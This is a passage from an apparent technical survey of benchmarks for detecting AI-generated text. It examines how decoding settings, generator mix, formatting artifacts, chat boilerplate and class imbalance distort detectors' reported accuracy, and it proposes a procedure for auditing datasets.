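where θᵢ is 1.2 for a token that has already appeared and 1 for any other. Suppose the model is choosing between "heat", which is already in the abstract and scores 6.0, and "warmth", which is new and scores 5.5. At temperature 1, "heat" has a 62% chance. The penalty cuts its score to 5.0 and its chance to 38%. With greedy decoding, the model would switch from "heat" to "warmth", although a physicist would keep writing "heat".

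In RAID, only the six open models, which anyone can download and run, support a repetition penalty. Each open model therefore has four settings (greedy or sampled, with or without the penalty), and each of the five closed models has two. This gives 6 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 34 machine texts for every human one, or 509,014 machine texts for the 14,971 human texts.

The table below gives the share of machine-written texts detected at a 5% false positive rate, for open models only. RADAR is a fine-tuned classifier.

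| Open-model texts | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, greedy | 99.9% | 98.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Chat, greedy, penalty | 86.6% | 74.5% | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| Chat, sampled | 99.7% | 96.2% | 85.6% | 97.7% |
| Chat, sampled, penalty | 60.6% | 40.5% | 66.4% | 72.5% |
| Base, greedy | 99.9% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 99.9% |
| Base, greedy, penalty | 62.3% | 56.1% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
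| Base, sampled | 72.4% | 79.7% | 48.3% | 89.0% |
| Base, sampled, penalty | 0.6% | 0.6% | 31.8% | 51.2% |

Dugan and colleagues report that a repetition penalty lowers accuracy by up to 38 points. That figure is probably an average over several conditions, because the table shows some much bigger losses, such as a 72-point drop for Binoculars on sampled text from base models. Accuracy probably falls because the penalty pushes the generator towards less predictable words, which zero-shot detectors treat as a sign of human writing. RADAR and Originality also become less accurate, but they still detect some of the texts on which Binoculars fails almost completely.

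It is unclear how often people outside research use a repetition penalty or greedy decoding. Closed models don't offer this penalty, though OpenAI has a related one that subtracts from a token's score instead of dividing it. Drayson and colleagues note that greedy decoding is rare in open-ended writing. Of RAID's 34 settings, 12 use the penalty, which makes detectors look worse, and another 11 use greedy decoding without it, which makes them look better. The remaining 11, sampled without a penalty, are probably the closest to what people get from a chat service. The other settings are still useful as stress tests, but a single average over all 34 doesn't represent detector performance in any situation a user would recognise.

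A moderate change in temperature can also affect classifier scores. In OpenTuringBench, the best F1 score for identifying the generator fell from 0.997 at the default temperature to 0.983 at 0.7 and 0.886 at 1.0. Identifying the generator is harder than distinguishing human from machine text, so scores on the easier task may not fall by the same amount.

### What should count as several generators

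If a benchmark uses only one generator, detectors can rely on superficial differences between human and machine-written texts. When Li and colleagues compared human texts from a single domain with output from a single model, GPT-J-6B, even the frequency of dates and ordinal numbers differed noticeably between the two classes. Such differences shrank when they added more models and domains.

Some detectors suffered badly from the extra variety. The experiment below stayed within one domain at a time but replaced GPT-J-6B with MAGE's full set of 27 models:

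| Detector | AUROC, GPT-J-6B only | AUROC, all 27 models |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FastText | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| GLTR | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DetectGPT | 0.92 | 0.57 |

DetectGPT's performance dropped the most because it works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which are unavailable when there are many unknown generators. With GPT-J-6B alone, these four detectors would have seemed nearly equivalent.

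The number of generators can overstate a dataset's variety. MAGE's 27 models come from seven families, but two thirds of them belong to just three, with nine versions of OPT, five of FLAN-T5 and four of LLaMA. Versions of one model usually share most of their training data and design, so their output may differ very little.

La Cava and Tagarelli tested the effect of model size by replacing two of their seven generators, each with about 8 billion parameters, with versions of about 70 billion from the same families. They did not retrain the detectors, and measured how well they identified the model family behind each text. Four of the five fine-tuned detectors lost 1.3 points of F1 or less. The fifth, DeTeCtive, fell from 0.997 to 0.742, about what one would expect if it had failed to identify any text from the two larger models. Overall, a larger version of the same model seems to add little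 that is new to a detector.

The gap in detection rates between base and chat models is much wider. For text sampled without a repetition penalty, Binoculars detects 99.7% of the output from RAID's open chat models and 72.4% from its open base models. A benchmark should therefore include both, even though few people write with base models.

A benchmark should include both open and closed models. Closed models produce much of the machine text that people read. Open models let researchers control every setting and regenerate the texts later, and people who want to avoid a company's restrictions are likely to choose them.

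RAID uses a more varied set of generators than most datasets. Dugan and colleagues aimed to make the generators as different as possible, choosing the largest model from each family and excluding third-party fine-tuned versions. RAID's 11 generators still come from only five companies, and two are the same Cohere model accessed through different interfaces.

### How the mix sets the headline number

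Once a benchmark has several generators, its overall score is a weighted average, and the builder chooses the weights. RAID gives each open model twice the weight of a closed one, simply because open models offer the penalty. Binoculars' published results for each generator make it possible to recalculate its score for other mixes, with the false positive rate still at 5%:

| Machine texts in the test | Share caught by Binoculars |
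|---|---|
| RAID as published | 79.6% |
| All 11 generators, equal weight | 83.4% |
| Five closed models only | 96.2% |
| Three open base models only | 58.8% |

Nothing about the detector changes from row to row. A company could truthfully advertise 96% and a critic could truthfully report 59%.

*Attacking Only Half the Data*, a re-analysis from October 2026, found even larger gaps. It scored nine detectors on 720 machine texts from RAID, separately for each of 22 combinations of generator and decoding method (greedy or sampling). Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT text and 0.430 on sampled text from MPT, an open base model. This difference of 0.570 is about three times the 0.181 that Binoculars lost under the most damaging deliberate alteration of the texts in the same study. For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of generator and decoding mattered more than any alteration.

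With 720 texts in 22 groups, each group has about 33, so the standard error of the MPT result is roughly 0.05. The result is well below 1.000 but not clearly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The comparison also mixes the effects of model and decoding method, since every detector's best result came from greedy text and every worst result from sampled text. The 22 groups don't separate texts by repetition penalty either, so if the MPT sample includes penalised texts, they may explain much of the failure. The larger RAID results suggest that both model and decoding method matter. Binoculars' score falls by about 27 points when open base models switch from greedy decoding to sampling, and by about the same amount when sampled text comes from base models instead of chat models.

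The researchers attribute the weak results to text sampled from older base models. That fits most of the detectors, but Lastde, another method based on token probabilities, did worst on sampled GPT-4 text, with an AUROC of 0.400, so the hardest generator depends on the detector.

For AUROC, the effect of the mix is easy to calculate. If the human texts stay the same, the overall value is the average over the machine texts. With a share w from ChatGPT and the rest from sampled MPT, Binoculars would score

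AUROC = 1.000 · w + 0.430 · (1 − w).

A test set that is 90% ChatGPT text would give a score of 0.943, and an even split would give 0.715. Most published scores depend on a similar choice of proportions, which can't be seen from the score alone.

The mix of generators can also change which detector scores higher. In Qing and colleagues' results on the Chinese corpus C-ReD, one detection method scores 99.0 out of 100 on GPT-4o's texts and 30.5 on Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Another scores 1.5 on GPT-4o's texts and 66.5 on Claude 3.5 Haiku's, so their ranking would depend on which of the two models a benchmark used.

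Different prompts can't explain all of this variation. El Attar and colleagues used only continuation prompts, then trained and tested a simple classifier on one model family at a time, using 284 countable features of language, such as the variety of words. Its macro-F1 was 0.881 for EleutherAI's models and 0.627 for the GLM models. Each family has two models in the corpus, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference either.

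### How current the generators are

The best-known corpora use old generators. The original versions of MAGE and RAID include none more recent than 2023. By November 2026, researchers were evaluating newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026).

| Corpus or study | Most recent generators |
|---|---|
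| MAGE (2023) | GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA, with GPT-4 in a separate test set |
| RAID (2024) | GPT-4 as of June 2023, LLaMA 2 70B, Mistral 7B |
| OpenTuringBench (2025) | open models available in late 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 |
| C-ReD (2026) | models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| El Attar and colleagues (2026) | GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Scout, with GPT-5.6-sol in a separate test set |

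Dataset builders rarely start again, partly because generating the texts takes so much computing time. Running RAID's open models took nearly 15,000 GPU hours. Adding new generators to an old corpus, as El Attar and colleagues did, takes less computing time but changes the mix slowly. They added three models to MAGE's 27, so nine tenths of the generators in the main corpus are still the old ones. Several of the original model families have had no newer models to add. Their GPT-5.6-sol texts are more useful for checking performance on current models, because they continue the same human texts as the GPT-4 set and so can be compared with it directly.

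Newer text seems harder to detect, though perhaps only slightly. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested three generations of language models as detectors of text written by three generations of models. On text from the oldest generators, F1 rose from 21.6% for the oldest detectors to 54.1% for the middle ones and 94.2% for the newest. Changing the age of the text had a smaller effect. The middle detectors' F1 fell from about 54% on older text to 49% on the newest, and the newest detectors also did somewhat worse on the newest text. Averaged over all detectors, Llama 3.3 70B was the easiest generator to detect, at 74%, and Claude Opus 4.7 the hardest, at 64.1%.

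The study uses general language models as judges, so its results may not hold for fine-tuned classifiers or for Binoculars. The gap between Llama and Claude could also reflect the two developers' styles as much as the models' ages. Still, a ten-point spread is small compared with the differences RAID's decoding settings can produce. An outdated benchmark will therefore probably overstate a detector's accuracy on current chat models if its texts come mostly from ChatGPT in 2023, but it could understate that accuracy if a large share of them were generated by base models with sampling.

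## Formatting and boilerplate that give the class away

Benchmark builders usually collect human and machine texts in different ways. They scrape human texts from websites or convert them from other file formats, which leaves traces such as line breaks at a fixed width. They get machine texts from an API, an interface that returns a model's reply to a program as clean text, sometimes with a chat model's remarks at the start. A human abstract on heat flow might come in lines of 76 characters, while the machine version is one long line that begins "Here is an abstract".

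Researchers call a difference like this an artifact because it comes from how builders assembled the dataset, not from who wrote the texts. Builders know about the risk but tend to check only one class for it. Wang and colleagues warned that multiple newlines and bullet points in machine texts could help detectors, but the most damaging artifact in M4 turned out to be in the human texts.

### Artifacts and real differences of style

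One way to tell an artifact from a difference of style is to ask whether it would remain if every text had been stored and processed in the same way. Differences in line wrapping are artifacts because they would disappear, while a model's heavy use of em dashes would remain and is therefore a matter of style.

*SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that some formatting habits come from the models themselves. The researchers trained a small classifier on 97 typographic features, including curly quotation marks, dashes and Markdown, which marks bold type with double asterisks. The classifier achieved a mean AUROC of 0.983 when separating the output of 17 generators from human posts on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and still achieved 0.889 after the researchers deleted every space and line break.

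With whitespace removed, the AUROC averaged 0.771 for five base models and 0.917 for the chat versions of the same models. Both comparisons used the same human texts, so the formatting of those texts can't explain the rise. The prompts differed somewhat, which may explain part of it, but the more likely cause is the extra training that turns a base model into a chat model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) links models' overuse of em dashes to the Markdown in their training data.

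Markdown is harder to classify. Stack Exchange and Reddit display a writer's asterisks as bold type, so whether a human post still contains them depends on the export method. Part of the 0.983 could therefore be an artifact. The surface features in *SV-Detect* (2026) include both em dashes, which are a writing habit, and leftover labels for the assistant's turn, which careful cleaning would have removed. A single score based on both kinds can't show how much each contributes.

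A difference between human and machine texts can also be real, rather than a file-handling error, but specific to one dataset. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) compares the data from two 2025 competitions, PAN and COLING. In PAN, whose human texts are largely fiction, the machine texts had the more varied vocabulary, with 0.590 distinct words per word of text against 0.555 for the human texts. In COLING, which draws on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, the human texts had the more varied vocabulary, with 0.626 against 0.608. A detector that treats varied vocabulary as a sign of machine writing would therefore be wrong about COLING. A classifier trained on 30 linguistic features of the PAN texts scored an F1 of 0.973 on PAN and 0.766 on COLING.

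### A classifier that ignores the words

The most thorough audit of formatting is Voznyuk and Grabovoy's *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (October 2026), which covers ten sets of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews from six published resources. For each set, Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on 27 surface features, none of which records which words a text contains. The features include text length, average word length, vocabulary variety, and the rates of punctuation, digits, line breaks and repeated spaces.

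This surface probe reached a macro-F1 between 0.833 and 0.997. The researchers then normalised the texts by replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones. They ran the probe again on the normalised texts. They also tested those four formatting features alone and, for comparison, a classifier that uses only the words.

| Subset | Probe, raw text | Probe, normalised | Four formatting features (AUROC) | Words only |
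|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval-2024, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| COLING-2025, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
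| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2, physics abstracts | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

Only the three arXiv subsets become much harder to classify when the formatting is removed. Every human abstract in the M4 and SemEval versions contains a double space, compared with 2.2% of machine abstracts in M4 and 2.0% in SemEval. Labelling SemEval abstracts as human if they contain a double space and as machine-generated otherwise is 99% accurate. The human abstracts also have a median line length of 76 characters, compared with about 480 for the machine texts. The COLING version no longer has the double-space problem, but 90.6% of its human abstracts contain line breaks, compared with 26.3% of its machine abstracts.

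The wrapping in M4's human abstracts probably comes from the way arXiv stores abstracts, not from PDF text extraction. Voznyuk and Grabovoy blame extraction in their abstract, but Wang and colleagues took M4's human abstracts from a public collection of arXiv data rather than from the papers themselves.

The other subsets are easy to classify for other reasons. Human reviews in M4 have a median length of 2,173 words, about twice that of the machine reviews, and length alone gives an AUROC of 0.78. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, the main clue is average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy accept as a real stylistic difference. However, both datasets use only ChatGPT, so the difference may hold only between scientists and that model.

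Voznyuk and Grabovoy also point out that the probe matches or beats the winners of the competitions these data come from. That comparison favors the probe, because it was trained and tested on random parts of the same subset, while the competitions tested entrants on domains and generators absent from the training data.

In the original M4 paper, a classifier that used only stylistic counts, such as numbers of characters and punctuation marks, separated human arXiv abstracts from ChatGPT's with 100% accuracy. A year later, Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on M4's arXiv abstracts. The model's macro-F1 was 0.99 on ChatGPT abstracts from M4 and 0.33 on abstracts from IDMGSP. They then applied SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a text contributed to a prediction, and found punctuation and whitespace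 among the most important features.

### Re-wrapping a text without changing a word

A cue in the data does not prove that a particular detector uses it. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of machine texts and left the words alone:

1. Measure the line lengths, double spaces, curly quotes and dashes of the human texts in a subset, and separately those of its machine texts.
2. Take a machine text and remove its formatting.
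3. Make one copy with formatting typical of the human texts.
4. Make a second copy, the placebo, with formatting typical of the machine texts.
5. Check by program that both copies have exactly the same letters and digits as the original.
6. Run the detector on both copies.

The placebo matters because any edit might change a detector's classification. Suppose a detector correctly flags 200 machine texts. If human formatting causes it to classify 110 of them as human, and the placebo causes it to classify 10 as human, the net share of reversed decisions is (110 − 10) / 200, or 50%.

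The researchers also measured the average change in score over all N machine texts, including those that the detector had missed:

Δ = (1/N) · Σ [s(text with machine formatting) − s(text with human formatting)].

They tested three public detectors, none trained on these benchmarks, on 500 machine texts from each subset. The table gives the ranges over the three arXiv subsets.

| Detector | Machine texts caught originally | Correct decisions reversed, net of placebo | Δ |
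|---|---|---|---|
| HC3's RoBERTa detector | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

Voznyuk and Grabovoy write in their abstract that re-wrapping reverses 20–27% of one detector's correct decisions. That range matches the change in the HC3 detector's score, whereas the share of correct decisions reversed in their results is 42–58%, about twice as high. However, the HC3 detector caught at most 222 of the 500 texts in any arXiv subset before re-wrapping, and the texts it caught may not be typical, so the researchers sensibly treat the change in score as their main result.

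Two of the other subsets work as controls. In IDMGSP the pattern is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of machine introductions and in none of the human ones. If the HC3 detector responds to line breaks, Δ should be negative there, and it was −0.171. In CHEAT, where the classes have nearly the same formatting, Δ was −0.010, indistinguishable from zero. Both results fit a detector that responds to line breaks, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both.

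Giving human texts the machine formatting changed at most 2% of any detector's correct decisions. The formatting cue causes these three detectors to miss machine texts much more often than it causes them to flag human texts as machine-generated.

### Why the tokenizer matters

A tokenizer splits a text into tokens before a language model processes it. DeBERTa-v3's tokenizer merges repeated spaces and drops line breaks, so a wrapped abstract and an unwrapped one become the same input. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps both. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned the two models on the arXiv subsets, RoBERTa scored between 0.995 and 0.997 and DeBERTa between 0.687 and 0.773. DeBERTa's scores are close to those of the surface probe on normalised text. A leaderboard based on these subsets would rank RoBERTa far ahead, mostly because its tokenizer keeps whitespace.

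The ranking would not hold on other data. The researchers tested the arXiv-trained RoBERTa models on four subsets outside the M4 family, after removing near-duplicates of the training texts (M4 stores each human abstract several times). The macro-F1 was 0.333 on all four. A detector gets this score on a balanced test if it gives every text the same label, since one class has an F1 of 2/3 and the other an F1 of 0.

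Normalising the texts before training raised the average from 0.333 to 0.652. The gain depended on the training set, with final scores of about 0.74 for COLING, 0.68 for SemEval and 0.53 for M4. Even a detector that scores 0.74 is not good, but it is much better than one that only checks for line breaks. DeBERTa's transfer score over all pairs of subsets barely changed, from 0.649 to 0.651, as one would expect if whitespace was the cause.

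Across all ten subsets, the benefit for RoBERTa was smaller. Its average score on other subsets rose from 0.662 to 0.692, while its score on its own subset fell from 0.981 to 0.907. Voznyuk and Grabovoy present this as narrowing the gap between the two scores by a third, but about 70% of the narrowing comes from the lower score on its own subset. They also tried to keep raw formatting clues out of training by giving less weight to texts that the surface probe classified easily. This worked worse than normalisation alone because the probe classified nearly every text in the arXiv subsets easily, which left the detector almost nothing to learn from.

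### Chat boilerplate in DetectRL

Machine texts have their own artifacts. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, audited DetectRL, whose prepared files also contain mislabelled human texts. They read a sample of the machine texts, noted phrases that a chat model had addressed to its user, and wrote search patterns to count them. Of 56,000 machine texts, 20,325 matched at least one pattern.

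| Generator | Matching texts | Share of its texts | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | 13,796 | 98.5% | openings such as "Here is" |
| PaLM | 4,252 | 30.4% | refusals |
| Llama-2-70b | 1,990 | 14.2% | openings such as "Here is" |
| ChatGPT | 287 | 2.1% | words from the task, such as "abstract" |

Some matches are false alarms, because a word like "article" can appear in normal text. False alarms could change the figure for ChatGPT a lot but hardly affect the one for Claude-instant, which used a stock opening in 94.7% of its texts. Refusals are a different problem. When given examples of creative writing to imitate, PaLM refused 396 of 700 requests, so more than half of its responses contain no story.

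To test whether detectors use the boilerplate, Dingfelder and Riess fine-tuned RoBERTa on DetectRL's human and Claude texts. The model was 99.9% accurate on ordinary test texts. When they added the phrase "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title" to the start of 560 human texts, it classified only 68 (12.1%) as human. A second RoBERTa model, trained on a cleaned version of the data, classified 544 (97.1%) as human.

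The 12.1% shows that one phrase could outweigh everything else in the text, so the original 99.9% is weak evidence that the detector had learned much about Claude's prose. The 12.1% does not estimate false positives in practice, because no real author would begin a text with that phrase.

To clean the data, Dingfelder and Riess deleted refusals and cut any sentence containing another pattern. They then used a detector trained on the contaminated data to find texts where they had removed too little, and text length to find texts where they had removed too much. They had GPT-4.1-mini repair these texts, with instructions to change nothing else. Because it worked only on machine texts, any other small edits it made would be a new difference between the classes.

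### Numbered recipes in RAID

In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, the organisers of the RAID competition report that all the machine-written recipes in their data had numbered steps and none of the human ones did. Human abstracts in RAID also have regular line breaks that the machine abstracts lack. After the organisers removed the worst examples by hand, the score of a RoBERTa detector trained on RAID fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

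The three-point loss is an average over eight domains. If it came entirely from recipes and abstracts, each of those would have lost about 12 points. The cleaning was also partial, so a full cleaning might increase the loss.

The competition results suggest that some entrants relied on these cues. Averaged over all submissions, recipes and abstracts were the two easiest domains, which the organisers attribute to their formulaic style. At a false positive rate of 5%, however, one RoBERTa entry caught 98.8% of machine recipes and 83.1% of machine abstracts but less than 8% of machine texts in five of the other six domains. Binoculars, which was not trained on RAID, did slightly worse on recipes and abstracts than its average across domains. RADAR was not trained on RAID either, yet it did best on recipes. Formulaic writing probably explains part of the pattern and formatting another part.

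Numbered steps are also a borderline case. Chat models do tend to number instructions, but the numbering is an artifact in RAID because its human recipes come from a source that prints the steps as paragraphs, even though many people number theirs too.

### Why cleaning helped transfer in one study and not the other

Normalisation roughly doubled the transfer score of RoBERTa trained on arXiv subsets, but Dingfelder and Riess found no such benefit. They trained one RoBERTa on Claude's original arXiv abstracts in DetectRL and another on cleaned versions, then tested both on other domains and generators. On cleaned test texts, the detector trained on original data had an AUROC of 0.878, and the one trained on cleaned data had 0.854. The difference is small and they report one run of each, so cleaning probably had little effect.

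The two studies can both be right, because they differ in several ways:

- The DetectRL tests stayed within one benchmark. The same team had collected all the texts, so other regularities could carry over from one domain to the next. The arXiv-trained detectors faced data from other teams.
- The arXiv cue was in the human class. A detector that calls a text human only if it has line breaks will label everything machine-written on a dataset without them. A detector that looks for "Here is" may still have a use for other clues when the phrase is missing, and the DetectRL detector evidently had learned some.
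- The metrics differ. Macro-F1 depends on the threshold, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy do not report an AUROC for transfer, so their detectors may have ranked the texts better than 0.333 suggests.

The surface probe also did not predict which subsets would produce detectors that transfer badly. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.939 with how often re-wrapping reversed the HC3 detector's decisions, but only −0.164 with the loss in transfer. Neither figure is precise, because there are only ten subsets and six of them are related. One likely reason for the weak correlation with transfer loss is that the transfer average includes transfers between arXiv subsets, where the line breaks still help the detector. Another is that detectors trained on data without formatting artifacts can also fail on new data, for instance because they learned one model's style.

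A low probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will work elsewhere. Cleaning is still worth doing because it stops a benchmark from rewarding detectors for counting spaces, even if transfer doesn't improve.

### Gritsai and colleagues' quality measures

Gritsai and colleagues proposed a more general approach that uses statistics which should be similar for human and machine texts in a good dataset. The idea is attractive, but the statistics have serious problems.

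The first statistic concerns the shape of a text inside a language model. The model represents each token as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the persistent homology dimension (PHD) estimates how many of those dimensions the points really fill. Earlier work had found lower values for machine texts. Gritsai and colleagues measured this dimension in a window moving along each text and compared the resulting distributions for human texts, h, and machine texts, m:

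KL_TTS = | D(h‖m) − D(m‖h) |.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Its value usually depends on which distribution comes first. Subtracting one divergence from the other measures that asymmetry, not the distance between the classes. If h and m are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means d apart, both divergences equal d²/(2σ²), so KL_TTS is zero however large d is. Adding the two divergences would have avoided this problem.

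The other two statistics measure how far a text's overall representation moves after an edit. For Δ_shift, the researchers replaced each word with a synonym with 70% probability, then took the logarithm of the ratio of average human movement to average machine movement. For KL_shuffle, they reordered sentences, expressed each text's movement as a share of its class's total, and computed the divergence between the two lists of shares. As written, that formula compares human and machine texts by their position in the list, so reordering the file would change the result unless the texts are in matching pairs.

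| Dataset | Mean PHD, human / machine | KL_TTS | Δ_shift | KL_shuffle | F1 of fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 8.76 / 7.38 | 0.053 | 0.264 | 1.167 | 0.998 |
| Ghostbuster | 9.84 / 9.76 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.359 | 0.910 |
| OUTFOX | 8.96 / 11.48 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.237 | 0.901 |
| M4 | 7.26 / 8.59 | 0.036 | 0.107 | 0.483 | 0.987 |
| RuATD | 7.33 / 7.46 | 0.007 | 0.315 | 14.028 | 0.765 |

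The published values support these concerns. The average dimensions of the two classes are about two standard deviations apart in OUTFOX, a set of student essays, and almost equal in Ghostbuster, yet OUTFOX's KL_TTS is half of Ghostbuster's. RuATD has the worst values of all the datasets on both editing measures, which should mean that its classes are easy to separate, but it was the hardest for the fine-tuned detector. Gritsai and colleagues discard RuATD's KL_TTS because the texts are too short. M4's values are unremarkable, although a double space identifies nearly all its human arXiv abstracts.

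Gritsai and colleagues conclude that every dataset they examined fails at least one of their methods, but they set no threshold for failure. Their statistics may be a reason to look more closely at a dataset. Simple counts of line breaks and opening phrases are more informative for deciding whether to trust one, and much easier to check.

### An audit procedure

A builder can do most of the following in a day or two, before dividing the data into splits:

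1. **Read raw texts.** Take about 20 from each class, domain and generator, in an editor that displays spaces and line breaks. Wang and colleagues read 10 to 20 machine texts per domain and generator to check that they were plausible, a check that could not reveal wrapped lines in the human texts.
2. **Count surface features by class.** Compare line lengths, line breaks, double spaces, lists, quotation marks and the most common first five words, separately for each domain. An average over domains can hide a cue as strong as RAID's recipe lists.
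3. **Search for boilerplate and refusals.** Run the search patterns on the human texts as well, because matches there show how often a pattern picks up normal writing. Delete refusals together with their paired human texts, so that both classes keep the same subjects.
4. **Normalise everything with one program.** Keep the raw version too. Normalisation also removes real habits, such as a model's preference for curly quotes, and some users will want to study those.
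5. **Run a surface probe before and after.** Publish both scores and the strongest features. If the score stays high, find out whether the cause is style, length or something the program missed.
6. **Test a few detectors directly.** Re-wrap machine texts, with a placebo, and add common chat openings to human texts. At least one detector should have a tokenizer that keeps whitespace.

Dataset builders must apply every processing step to both classes, including cleaning, spelling correction, length limits and deliberate edits meant to fool detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, inserting invisible characters into only the machine texts raised the AUROC of a simple likelihood detector from 0.752 to 0.996. When the researchers inserted them into the human texts as well, the AUROC was 0.576.

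The rule also limits which tools a builder can use. A fixed search-and-replace program can run on all the texts without changing who wrote them, but a language model that rewrites the human texts makes their label uncertain. If a machine text needs a language model to repair it, it is safer to delete the text and generate another.

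## Class balance and what it does to the scores

Most of the corpora described so far contain more machine texts than human ones, because running another generator on the same prompts is easier than finding more text known to be written by a person. The ratio in the training split affects which label a classifier tends to give uncertain cases, and the ratio in the test split changes several of the usual metrics even if the detector stays the same.

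### Metrics that move with the ratio

Without its altered copies, RAID contains 523,985 texts, of which 509,014 are machine-generated. A program that labels every text "machine" therefore has an accuracy of 97.1%, while a detector that catches 90% of the machine texts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones has an accuracy of only 90.1%.

Macro-F1 is harder to inflate this way. Let π be the share of machine texts in the test set. The program that always answers "machine" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π on the machine class, so its F1 there is 2π / (1 + π). Its F1 on the human class is 0, because it never gives that answer. The mean of the two is

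macro-F1 = π / (1 + π).

This gives 0.333 when π = 0.5, the same score the arXiv-trained RoBERTa models got on other data. On RAID it gives 0.493, so even macro-F1 depends on the class ratio. The table compares this program with the detector above, whose true positive rate (TPR) is 90% and false positive rate (FPR) is 5% in every column.

| | 97.1% machine (RAID) | 50% machine | 5% machine |
|---|---|---|---|
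| Always "machine", accuracy | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Always "machine", macro-F1 | 0.493 | 0.333 | 0.048 |
| Detector, accuracy | 0.901 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Detector, precision | 0.998 | 0.947 | 0.486 |
| Detector, macro-F1 | 0.651 | 0.925 | 0.802 |

The effect can make a detector's worse result look like its better one. Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it as a detector and tested it on several collections, including these two. The last row is recalculated from the two error rates.

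| | MultiSocial (social media) | MIX (mixed sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Human / machine texts | 17,367 / 121,460 | 99,759 / 100,000 |
| Machine texts missed | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 5.2% | 22.2% |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.890 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.767 | 0.818 |
| Macro-F1 with the same error rates at 1:1 | 0.895 | 0.818 |

The detector wrongly flags four times as many human texts on MIX as on MultiSocial, yet its macro-F1 is higher on MIX. MultiSocial has seven machine texts for every human one, so the 15.7% of machine texts that the detector misses come to about 19,000, more than all the human texts in the set. Most of the texts it labels "human" are therefore machine-written, which greatly lowers its F1 on the human class. Macko and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold to maximise macro-F1 across their test sets, so the class ratios influenced the thresholds.

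Precision is just as sensitive to class balance. In *AI Generated Text Detection* (2026), a logistic regression has a precision of 0.64 on AI texts, which the researchers interpret as a high number of false alarms. Its FPR is high, at 17%, but its precision is also low because 73% of the test set is human-written. With equal classes, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.83. The researchers also report a neural network's false positives as 839 out of 13,311 samples, or 6.3%. Only 9,717 of those samples were human-written, so the FPR is 8.6%.

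TPR, FPR and AUROC do not depend on the ratio of human to machine texts. TPR uses only machine texts, FPR uses only human texts, and AUROC compares one text from each class at a time. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* lists AUROC with accuracy as unsuitable for RAID because of the class imbalance, but *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses it because imbalance does not affect it. The evidence supports using it. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), researchers cut about 1.8 million machine texts to 5,261 to match the number of human texts, and the mean AUROC changed by at most 0.001 for two simple classifiers and 0.018 for a third. A better objection to AUROC is that it averages over all thresholds, including those with unacceptably high false positive rates.

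The size of each class still limits how precisely anyone can measure these rates. RAID's half a million machine texts give a very precise estimate of a detector's TPR, but they don't make the estimate of its FPR any more precise. For an AUROC of A, the standard error is at most √(A(1 − A)/m), where m is the size of the smaller class.

### From benchmark scores to errors in use

A teacher or moderator mostly wants to know how likely it is that a flagged text is machine-written. That probability is the precision, and it depends on how common machine texts are where the detector is used. Out of N texts, πN are machine-written and the detector flags TPR · πN of them. It also flags FPR · (1 − π)N human texts. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

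precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

On a balanced benchmark, where half the texts are machine-written, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of 94.7%, so about one flag in twenty is a mistake. Suppose a university uses the same detector on 2,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written. The detector flags 90 of those 100, and 95 of the 1,900 that students wrote themselves. Its precision is now 90/185, or 48.6%, so more than half of the flagged essays were written by students.

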